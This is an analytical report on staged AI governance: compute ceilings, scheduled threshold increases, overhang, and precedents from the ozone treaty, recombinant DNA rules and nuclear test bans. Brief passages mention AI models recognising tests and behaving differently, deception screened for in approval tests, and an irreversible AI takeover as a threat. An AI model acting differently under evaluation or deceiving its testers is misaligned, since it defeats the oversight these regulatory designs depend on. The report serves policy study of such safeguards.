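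The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for ending it: alignment researchers with years of proven success, a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Governments might add others, such as a solution to unemployment. None of these conditions has a measurable threshold, and the articles of the agreement don't include them. The council could later write a plan for lifting the limits, but the draft has no intermediate steps or schedule for raising them.

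A country could also leave with 12 months' notice. It would have to surrender its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other members could still attack its AI facilities if it then tried to build superintelligence. Few governments would leave on those terms if they could stop complying instead.

If the agreement collapsed, the stock of chips would matter as much as it does in Forethought's objection to AI 2040. The draft lets chip production continue because existing AI services are valuable, although the council may cap yearly output. The draft acknowledges that a country with plenty of chips might build superintelligence before others could stop it. Destroying the chips and their supply chain might lengthen the time needed to build it to a decade or more, but the draft doesn't treat that gain as clearly worth losing the services.

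### How long the design would work

The authors believed in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they were less sure it would be if adopted later. They wrote that August that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much just by running. The speed-up that METR later found at Anthropic suggests that this assumption is no longer true.

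The research ban would cover research done by AI models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that research from ordinary inference. According to the paper, this is much harder than detecting a training run. The draft requires members to switch off any chips whose use they cannot verify. The agreement is meant to preserve today's AI services, but this rule could shut many of them down unless inspectors learn to tell a customer's coding job from an AI company's research.

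### Costs and objections

The authors concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up America's technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and cost industry and investors a great deal. They consider this worthwhile because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or who counts only people alive today, as Bostrom does in his model, could reasonably conclude that decades of delay are not worth it.

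People who agree that the risk is high may still disagree about how long the halt should last. AI 2040 would resume development partly so that more capable systems can help with alignment. MIRI's researchers reply that the first systems able to do this work might be untrustworthy or too weak to solve the problem, and that building stronger ones would add to the danger. Settling this would require evidence about systems that don't yet exist. But if alignment research does depend on better models, a ceiling below GPT-4's compute would keep researchers from having them for as long as it lasted.

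Restricting research is also a serious step in a free society, and the authors call it "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main American precedent is the law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment somebody creates it, even outside government. Whether that law is constitutional remains unresolved. The government sued a magazine in 1979 over an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research is a much larger field with far more civilian uses, so a ban on publishing and teaching parts of it would probably face stronger challenges.

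Another objection is that the agreement would give two governments too much power. They would control who could own large numbers of AI chips, and could amend the agreement without other members' consent. Countries outside it would find it hard to buy chips. If they tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. The paper admits that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argues that an AI race is worse because it might leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban. It also gives other countries little reason to accept rules they have no vote on.

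One risk of the staged approach is that governments adopt the first stages and never get to the later ones. A joint declaration, a hotline and yearly reports are easy to adopt and let leaders claim progress, but they don't slow AI development. Scher and colleagues argue that arms control usually develops in stages and that early steps allow some action before there is political will for the rest. Records of chips would help any later agreement.

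But delay would make that agreement harder to enforce. The authors warn that chips will spread, governments may build secret data centres, and merely running a model may become dangerous. The START nuclear treaty of 1991 took nine years to negotiate, on and off. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for that long, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as one of nearly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the original algorithms, so the ceiling would be about 20,000 times too high on the day it took effect. Negotiators could choose a lower number, but by then unmonitored home computers might be able to exceed it.

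## Raising a training-compute ceiling on a schedule

MIRI's researchers would have to keep lowering their ceiling to stop capability from growing. A government that wanted AI to keep advancing, only more slowly, could instead publish a timetable for raising a ceiling. The blogger Larks proposed one on 12 January 2025 in *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*. Every company that trains frontier models would follow the same calendar:

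1. Each company registers a plan with the regulator in advance, describing how it expects its model to behave and what would make it stop the training run.
2. On 1 January the regulator raises the limit on the size of a training run, and companies may start training the registered models.
3. The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together. It takes later ones in order of arrival.
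4. The regulator tests the models until the end of the year. On 31 December it approves for sale those that behave as expected and show no signs of misalignment or deception.
5. If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next increase until some do.
6. Once a size is two or three generations old, anyone may train models of that size without oversight.

Because of the June deadline, a company that finishes training in a month gets approval no sooner than one that takes six, so it gains nothing by cutting corners to finish early. The registered plans reward companies that understand their models well enough to predict them, and any plans made public would warn people of what was coming.

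Larks allows six months for testing but would accept less if evaluators could work faster. Competitors could also try to provoke unsafe behaviour in each other's models. They would know where to look if they had already fixed the same fault in their own.

Alignment researchers would then have a year to try out theories on the approved models and build tests for the next generation. If no company passes, the postponement gives the researchers more time. Deregulating older model sizes protects companies from an overcautious regulator, because a wrongly rejected model would be delayed but not banned forever. Customers could use an approved model with few restrictions, much as doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions it wasn't approved to treat.

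Larks's proposal relies on access to the American market to make companies comply. Frontier runs are so expensive that it would be foolish to train a model that nobody could sell in the US. This argument is less convincing for Chinese companies that sell mainly at home or give their models away, though Larks would also use export controls on chips as leverage.

### Gaps in the calendar

Larks wants researchers to study each generation before companies train the next. But if the regulator approves models on 31 December and raises the limit the next day, companies can start training the next generation before outside researchers have had a day to study the last one. The researchers would still have six months to prepare tests before the new models arrived. A longer cycle would give them more time, and Larks leaves the pace open.

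The training window favours companies with many chips. If a run at the limit takes the leader six months, a company with half as many chips needs twelve, so it submits its model just as the leader's goes on sale. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to grow to about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. A six-month window would then force even the leaders to use more chips at once.

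Approval also covers only commercial release. While the regulator tests a model, its developer could use it internally, for instance to speed up research on the next model. One reader of the plan also worried that a company might find a far more efficient method, use it to train a powerful model and never submit that model for approval. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would help with internal use but not with undeclared models.

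The same reader expected the regulator to impose an unlimited pause as AI approached superintelligence, because every model would be at least somewhat dangerous. Larks considers an indefinite stop unacceptable and points to the deregulation rule as a safeguard. But if no model passes, the limit stays where it is and no model size gets two generations older. The safeguard therefore works against a regulator that wrongly rejects one company's model, but not against one that rejects every model.

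Deregulating training runs of a given size also frees more capability than it seems to. Suppose the compute limit and the efficiency of training both triple every year, and after two years the regulator stops regulating runs of the original size. Better methods now give a run of that size nine times its original effective compute. The previous year's frontier models had the same effective compute, with three times the original compute and three times the efficiency. The deregulated models would therefore be two years behind the frontier in size but only one year behind in capability.

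Larks admits that the plan doesn't address risks from models trained with far less compute than frontier models, and doubts that regulators could do much about new algorithms. Regulators can count compute and run tests that everyone has agreed on, but Larks doesn't trust them to recognise an algorithmic breakthrough.

### Yearly or monthly steps

A reader asked why the regulator should raise the limit only once a year, for example by a factor of three, rather than a little every week or month. Tripling the limit once a year is equivalent to raising it by about 10% a month or 2% a week.

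Larks replied that smaller steps might make the tests more reliable. The plan assumes that tests developed on one generation still work on the next, which is more likely if the next model is only slightly larger. A regulator that found a problem could also stop after a small step.

But companies would have a reason to hurry again, because a model would soon be out of date. With monthly increases, a company that spent three extra months on training would release its model when rivals could already be training ones about 30% larger. The regulator would also find it harder to notice a model that behaves oddly, because it could no longer test models of the same size side by side.

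The reader suggested solving the first problem by fixing the time that each model spends in training and testing, whatever month it starts. A company would then gain nothing by finishing early. Fixing the time would not restore the side-by-side tests, though, and a model trained with 10% more compute may differ too little from the last one for any test to detect the change. A regulator could raise the limit monthly but hold a full review only each time the limit had tripled, which would keep the steps small and the reviews informative.

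A threefold limit would slow progress only mildly at either frequency. At the recent rate of growth, companies would triple their training compute in about eight months anyway. If efficiency also triples every year, a year under the limit would produce roughly as much progress as ten months without it.

### Releasing a ceiling after a freeze

A ceiling that has stayed fixed for some time is harder to raise because an overhang of unused compute has built up. Larks argues that the plan avoids overhangs because a new maximum follows every increase. This prevents a sudden jump, but the unused compute remains until the limit reaches what companies can afford.

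Suppose a government fixes the ceiling at the size of today's largest run for two years. Meanwhile, the largest run that a leading company could afford grows fivefold a year, and training becomes three times as efficient every year. If the government then lifts the ceiling in one step, leading companies can start runs 25 times larger than the ceiling allowed.

Suppose the government instead doubles the ceiling every quarter. The ceiling grows 16-fold a year while affordable compute grows fivefold, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 3.2 each year. It closes after ln 25 / ln 3.2, or about 2.8 years, when runs are over 2,000 times as large as under the freeze. No step is larger than a doubling, but compute grows much faster than normal the whole time. To avoid that, the government could raise the ceiling only fivefold a year, which would keep the industry two years behind its old trend, with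 a 25-fold overhang, for as long as the limit lasted.

Training would become more efficient even during the freeze. After two years, a run at the ceiling would achieve what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. Only a limit on research, such as felipecalerof's cap on R&D compute, could slow these gains.

A slow timetable may never close the gap. In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023), Cleo Nardo suggested that the largest training run should grow by at most 58% a year until 2050, a target meant to unite people as the 2°C target did for climate policy. The limit would be 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, 10²⁵ in 2027 and 10²⁶ in 2032. Nardo anchored it to the start of 2022 so that nobody could get a looser limit by delaying the talks. This made the timetable much stricter, because GPT-4 had already exceeded the limit for every year before 2029. One reader thought that companies without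 a model like GPT-4 would be far less likely to accept this than a limit that started at the current level.

### How fast the gap would grow

The fivefold annual rate roughly matches the current estimates for the largest models in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates growth of only 3.55-fold a year, based on the roughly 24,000 chips used for GPT-4 in 2022 and the 400,000 to 500,000 faster ones planned for a single site in 2026. This figure measures growth in the machines' total speed and leaves out changes in how long training runs last. Epoch AI finds that runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year, and 3.55 × 1.4 is almost exactly five. Growth in training compute could therefore slow once runs stop getting longer, unless companies add chips faster.

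However, all these estimates describe companies that were free to build larger models and spent more every year to do so. According to Epoch AI, training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys has risen only 1.49-fold. If training budgets stopped growing during a freeze, affordable compute would rise at the lower rate. If runs instead kept pace with the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, they would grow 2.5-fold a year. The choice matters a great deal for a two-year freeze:

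| Assumption about affordable compute | Growth per year | Gap after two years | Time to close it, doubling every quarter | Time to close it, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets stay flat | 1.49-fold | 2.2-fold | 4 months | 10 months |
| Runs keep pace with chip sales | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold | 1 year | 3.9 years |
| Runs grow with the largest machines | 3.55-fold | 12.6-fold | 1.7 years | 21 years |
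| The recent trend continues | 5-fold | 25-fold | 2.8 years | Never |

Nobody can know in advance which row will apply, so a government would do better to measure the gap towards the end of the freeze and choose the steps then. By the same arithmetic, Nardo's rate of 58% a year would close a gap only if budgets stayed nearly flat, and even then a 25-fold gap would take about half a century to close.

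The threefold figure for efficiency is much less certain. It agrees with several older estimates, including the halving time of about eight months that Carlsmith cites. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines a nearly identical figure with a similar one for image recognition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, although one is a guess by Amodei and another comes from falling prices.

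But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. The data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also yield different estimates, of about sixfold, tenfold or 20-fold, depending on the method of analysis.

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would improve 100-fold during a two-year freeze. Developers would then make more progress under the frozen ceiling than they would gain from the government lifting it all at once. If efficiency only doubled each year, it would improve fourfold over the same period.

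A ceiling might reduce these gains if many of them depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found in experiments that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. But Epoch AI observes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explain this more easily than scale does. Companies could still improve their data under a ceiling.

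### Why a small compute step can be a large capability step

Until about 2024, regulators could treat the size of a training run as a rough guide to what a model could do. According to an analysis by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. More compute usually meant a larger model, more data and better results.

This changed with *reasoning training*, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI probably made its o1 model by adding this training to GPT-4o. The extra training likely took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Yet o1 in its strongest setting scored 77% on a set of very hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on difficult mathematics problems, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Part of the improvement came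 from letting the model think for longer, which uses inference compute. Epoch AI estimates that the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent the same training compute on more pretraining.

Under a ceiling that rose by 10% a month, one month's increase would have covered all of o1's additional training. OpenAI could probably have made the same jump under a frozen ceiling by cutting pretraining slightly. Similarly, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

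Fast progress has continued, which suggests that these were not one-off gains from a new method. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The long-run growth rate of training compute, fivefold a year, does not show this change in pace. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned early on that the shift to reasoning could undermine laws based on the scale of pretraining.

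Companies can also use compute that a limit on single training runs does not count. DistilBERT, an early product of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the compute used to train that model. Most rules count only the compute used to train the smaller model and leave out the larger model's.

Distillation is a bigger problem for Larks's deregulated sizes than for the ceiling, since it mainly helps a small model approach what a larger one can already do. A company could distil an approved frontier model into one small enough to need no approval. A similar question is whether to count the compute used to produce artificial training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU's rules count this compute, while President Biden's executive order on AI did not.

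A finished model can also improve without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes Claude a much better programmer by connecting it to other software. Larks asks whether approval should cover how people use a model as well as the model itself. If it did, companies might need new approval whenever they added a tool or let the model think for longer. Otherwise, a model approved in December could be considerably more capable by March.

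Compute is still useful to a regulator because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an auditor can check the amount afterwards. Epoch AI suggests using compute to decide which models deserve closer study, and other tests to decide how capable they are. LawAI, a legal research institute, also prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures. It expects any threshold to become obsolete, so it wants regulators to be able to update the definitions quickly and easily.

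Growing training runs are already a problem for fixed compute thresholds. The Biden administration's last export framework placed requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that typical training runs grow four- to fivefold a year. Raising the ceiling automatically on a schedule accounts for larger runs, but not for new methods such as reasoning training.

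### Steps measured in capability

A regulator could instead limit how much more capable each generation may be, but it would first need a scale for measuring capability. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, proposing that companies devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time AI reaches 205 points. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model when the worst AI attack so far took place, scores 169. At 14 points a year, AI would reach 205 in about two and a half years.

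A rule for raising a ceiling could use the same scale, for example by having the regulator pause for a review after every five points. ptd notes that five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. At the current rate, there would be a review about every four months.

Each dangerous capability would need its own limit, because a model could become much better at hacking while its average score rose only slightly. The tests would have to include the tools and thinking time that users would have. The regulator would have to keep some questions secret and replace tests that had become too easy, while keeping old and new scores comparable. A reader of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* compared replacing tests this way to how economists measure inflation with a basket of goods that changes over time.

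The harder problem is that nobody can measure a model's capability before training, which is why MIRI's researchers chose to limit compute instead. Companies could test the unfinished model at intervals and stop training once it reached the level in their registered plan. The tests would have to be more frequent during reasoning training, when capability can rise quickly with little compute. Inspectors would also need access to the training records to check that a company had stopped.

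Another reader of Nardo's proposal suggested that regulators limit compute directly but use test results to adjust the limit, which avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose a regulator wants effective compute to grow ninefold a year. If tests show that efficiency has tripled, it can let the ceiling triple. If efficiency has risen tenfold, it has to lower the ceiling by 10%.

Nardo would build the adjustment into the count, so a run using a method ten times as efficient would count as ten times as large. Either way, the regulator needs a good estimate of efficiency, and the range of twofold to 50-fold shows that public data can't provide one. A company's own experiments, which compare old and new methods at the same scale, would be a better source if inspectors could see them.

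A regulator also can't tell from measured capability whether safety work has kept up. Forethought's speed limit for AI companies depends on how fast a company can safely advance, so a company with better safeguards could take larger steps. Amodei's outline for legislation in November 2026 included safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Larks's plan has a weaker version of this condition, since the ceiling can rise for everyone as soon as some models pass. A stricter regulator could raise it only for companies whose own models had passed, which would also give each company more reason to get safety right the first time.

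## Precedents: ozone-depleting chemicals, recombinant DNA and nuclear tests

Staged limits on AI are mostly still proposals, but governments and scientists have limited other technologies in stages. The Montreal Protocol began with partial cuts to a few ozone-depleting chemicals and grew into a near-total ban. American rules on recombinant DNA began strict and loosened over several years. Limits on nuclear tests widened for three decades and then stalled.

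### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) covered only eight: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators and foams, and three halons, common in fire extinguishers. Countries signed it in September 1987, agreeing to hold their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989 and to cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. For halons, they agreed only to a freeze from about 1992. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years.

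The treaty's designers made the limits hard to weaken. Members measured the cuts against 1986, which had already ended, so a rich country could not get a looser limit by producing more before the rules began. The second CFC cut would take effect unless members voted to stop it by a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least two-thirds of total consumption.

Tightening the limits was easier. Expert panels had to review the science, technology and economics for each assessment, the first in 1990 and the rest at least every four years after that. Members could then vote for an *adjustment*, meaning a deeper or earlier cut in a chemical already on the list. They had to try for consensus first, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority was enough, provided it accounted for at least half of total consumption. Six months after official notice, an adjustment bound every member, including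 those that had voted against it, and no parliament had to ratify it. Members have added new chemicals through amendments, which bind only the countries that ratify them.

Members soon used both methods. In London in June 1990, they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000 and added other chemicals to the treaty, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The adjustments took effect about eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In Copenhagen in November 1992, members brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996 and added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and the pesticide methyl bromide. The Copenhagen adjustments bound all members, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The original treaty would still have allowed rich countries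 half their 1986 consumption of CFCs in 1998, but the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* allowed them none by then, except for uses that members had agreed were essential.

Substitutes made such rapid tightening affordable but created new problems. HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs, do less damage to ozone but still do some, so members had to phase them out too. Manufacturers then turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. A 2016 amendment limits those as well. Members could respond to each shift because the treaty let them add chemicals to the list of those it controls.

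### What an AI treaty could borrow

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence, cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* But Scher warns the audience not to conclude that an AI treaty would be routine, since governments have done similar things only to some extent.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is probably the part most worth copying. It lets a majority outvote a reluctant member, whereas MIRI's draft would let either the US or China veto a permanently lower ceiling. Neither country is likely to accept being outvoted on AI. If votes were weighted by AI compute, as the ozone treaty weighted them by consumption, the US could probably block any change alone, but China could not.

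The procedure would also be slow for AI. Members must see a proposal six months before they vote, and the change takes effect at least six months after the vote, so a tighter limit takes at least a year. By then, better algorithms could let developers build considerably more capable systems under the same compute ceiling.

Checks on AI development would also have to be faster than those under the ozone treaty. The treaty relies largely on members' own figures, which they report up to nine months after each year ends. Other countries might therefore not learn of something that happened in January until 21 months later. In that time, a company could complete two frontier training runs, even if each took nine months, as Epoch AI expects.

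The treaty weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone. A tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11, and members can revise these weights as knowledge improves. Nardo's idea of giving more weight to training runs that use more efficient methods works the same way, but AI methods keep changing, unlike a molecule's effect on ozone.

Substitutes also work differently in AI. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, so its manufacturer gives up little. Nothing yet gives an AI company the profits of a more capable model without the dangers. When compute is scarce, companies can use better algorithms instead, but these restore the capability the limit is meant to hold back. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold could replace some uses of general models, though probably not most.

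The ozone treaty also put pressure on countries outside it. Within a year of it taking effect, members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 their exports to non-members counted as part of their own consumption. Every country eventually joined. Governments could restrict trade in AI chips in a similar way, since so few companies make the most advanced ones, but trained models and research methods are harder to stop at a border.

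An overhang was hardly a concern, because members never intended to lift the limits. Members also let people keep their old refrigerators, much as MIRI's draft would let companies keep running existing models. Unlike an old refrigerator, however, an existing AI model may be able to help with research on its successor.

### Recombinant DNA: from a pause to an exemption

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing *recombinant DNA*. Some worried that bacteria with new genes might cause new diseases (Michigan Public, 2025). In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Berg was going to put the result into live bacteria next, but he stopped after another scientist raised concerns. The following year Herbert Boyer described a much easier technique, which made a huge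 range of such experiments possible.

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Berg, asked scientists to postpone certain kinds of experiment. The committee had reasons to think the experiments could cause harm, but no evidence that anyone had been harmed. Everyone appears to have complied, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for MIRI.

The pause ended with a conference of about 150 scientists at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They decided that most of the work could resume if the safeguards for each experiment matched its estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of containment, ranging from ordinary laboratory hygiene to facilities with airlocks, filtered air and exit showers. The riskier experiments also required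 weakened bacteria or viruses that would not easily multiply outside the laboratory. Scientists were to keep postponing a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes or growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The scientists still knew little about the hazards, but they had learned that they could build much weaker bacteria, which they expected to make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Because this was uncertain, they wanted to start with the strictest protections and adjust them as evidence came in.

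The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

Fredrickson, then the NIH director, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revising. Molecular biologists had written them without enough advice from experts on infections, who thought it unlikely that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, could become an epidemic germ. But the guidelines included no procedure for changing them. In May 1977 opponents of the research filed two lawsuits, one seeking to block a study meant to assess the risks. A workshop that June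 brought together old and new findings about the bacteria, and NIH published a proposed revision in September. Hearings and environmental reviews followed. Meanwhile, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. The revised guidelines did not take effect until January 1979, and the original ones hardly changed in the roughly 30 months before then.

The new version had a procedure for revision. NIH had to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director then made the final decision. After that, the rules loosened much faster:

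| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | NIH exempts many experiments that it now considers harmless and lowers containment for others. |
| January 1980 | NIH lowers containment for some work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. Many researchers now have to notify only a local committee. |
| November 1980 | NIH lowers containment further, including for other host organisms. |
| July 1981 | NIH exempts research with K-12 and a few other hosts. |
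| April 1982 | NIH keeps the guidelines mandatory for institutions it funds, after considering a voluntary code. Certain experiments still need review in advance. |

The argument for the first steps relied mainly on what specialists knew about K-12. The argument for later steps could also rely on years of experience, and by 1982 many people believed the early estimates had exaggerated the risk.

### What Asilomar can teach about AI

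For the conference's 50th anniversary, someone told Michigan Public that it had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many ways. Grace compares it with efforts to prepare for the risks of AI. In both cases, people faced a new kind of hazard, had to rely on complicated arguments, and had few safe opportunities to learn from mistakes. In 2015 the two cases still differed clearly in who led the work and how close the danger was. Eminent biologists had led the work on recombinant DNA, but AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists had also worried about experiments they could already do, while the feared AI systems seemed at least 15 years away. Both differences have since shrunk, as the open letter of July 2026 and the Hugging Face breach show.

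Biologists could define a risky experiment more easily than AI developers can, because they could identify it by its ingredients, such as a toxin gene, a dangerous virus or a large volume of bacteria. IFP's plan for automated AI research depends instead on the purpose or results of the research, which are harder to check. NIH could also withhold funding from researchers who broke the rules. AI companies have private investors, so a government would need another way to put pressure on them, such as restricting their access to chips.

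The evidence was also easier to gather because K-12 stayed the same, so each year of safe research provided some evidence about the next. A year without accidents is weaker evidence about a new AI model, which may be far more capable than the last one. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which bacteria cannot do.

Asilomar cannot show whether staged lifting works against a serious danger, because the feared hazards turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace imagines that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that precautions halve the chance. The precautions halve the problem if each escape gives people a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape would devastate civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month. AI safeguards that halved the chance of an irreversible takeover would likewise only delay it. The weakened bacteria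 were also less safe than the scientists had believed, so the actual precautions might have helped less than expected.

The case also provides little evidence about overhang. Techniques improved while the guidelines stayed the same, and researchers could use the improved techniques as each restriction ended. This might have mattered a great deal if the experiments had been dangerous.

The pause led to a public outcry and threats of regulation that few people had expected. Distillations reports that in 1977, after this reaction, Berg said he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again. Fredrickson thought the pause had led to "dangerous overreaction" but still recommended the same initial response to the next uncertain risk. AI researchers may be less willing to ask for a temporary limit if they expect it to stay unchanged for years. NIH could have reduced that problem by including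 a revision procedure in its 1976 guidelines.

### Nuclear tests

The US, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the first treaty limiting nuclear tests on 5 August 1963. It took effect that October and banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Countries could still test underground if the radioactive debris stayed within their borders, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Fallout from tests in the open frightened the public and was easy to detect, but underground tests were harder to check, and the three governments had failed to agree on inspections.

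Testing moved underground. In the decade before 1976, both superpowers carried out many tests above 150 kilotons, according to the US government paper *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. A 150-kiloton explosion is about ten times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

In July 1974 the two countries agreed on 150 kilotons as the limit for underground tests. They chose the limit partly for political reasons. Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that both governments wanted an agreement to strengthen the thaw in their relations, and wanted it ready for President Nixon's visit to Moscow. The delegations were to leave the number blank in the draft text for the leaders to settle at their summit.

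The limit reduced the explosive force of new warheads, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), but both countries could keep testing smaller ones. Neither ratified the treaty for many years, although each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, after they agreed on new verification rules, according to FAS.

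The superpowers also had to deal with explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, because a country could have used these to test weapons. They negotiated for 18 months to write a second treaty, which applied the same limit to peaceful explosions. An AI inspector would face a similar problem every day, because companies could describe research as customer service.

The 1963 treaty and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty both contained promises to end all testing, according to Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began only in January 1994, according to the Nuclear Museum. NTI, a nonprofit focused on nuclear threats, notes that the resulting treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but has not entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999.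 By contrast, the Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, as long as those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

The US stopped testing in 1992, before the negotiations began. It turned to computer simulations and experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction, so weapons work again shifted to methods that were still allowed.

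### Warnings for AI from the test bans

The 1963 treaty removed the most visible harm and probably reduced public pressure for a complete ban. A narrow limit on AI could have the same effect. If governments stopped companies from releasing dangerous models, voters might lose interest while the companies kept using those models internally.

Nuclear tests are in some ways easier to limit than AI. A 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, but a training run of a given size produces a more capable model each year. Instruments in other countries can also detect a large underground explosion, whereas a satellite can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing.

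The number of countries involved is more similar. Only a few had nuclear weapons in 1963, and only a few can train frontier AI models now. France and China did not sign the 1963 treaty, though both later abided by its terms. As the cost of training falls, more countries would be able to undermine an AI agreement by staying outside it.

Nuclear testing also shows how quickly a pause can end. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within about two months had set off dozens of explosions, including the largest ever. The pause had not stopped preparations for new tests. An AI company could use a pause in large training runs to prepare many runs to start once it ended, unless the pause also limited research.

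The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, accepts nuclear arms control, with its red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels, as a model for governing AI. But it doubts the model would work for enforcement, since neither the US nor China could confirm that the other had slowed down. Inspectors inside AI companies might provide some of that confirmation if both governments let them in.

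### Phased arms reductions

Treaties that reduced nuclear arsenals gave countries time to comply. New START, for example, allowed the US and Russia seven years to reach its limits on warheads and launchers. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests applying this approach to the release of frontier models. The required gap between a company's releases would grow, perhaps by two weeks each time, until it reached 12 or 24 weeks. Companies would use the extra time for safety testing and could shorten the gaps again if a competitor cheated.

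Anyone can see when a company releases a model, so compliance would be easy to check. The post also argues that Chinese companies might agree because a few weeks would matter little to developers already several months behind. But the steps are so small that a company that normally released a frontier model every six weeks would need nine releases and 144 weeks, almost three years, to complete a gap of 24 weeks. And unlike arms reductions, which removed weapons that inspectors could count, a delayed release would leave the company with the model, which it could use to develop the next one.
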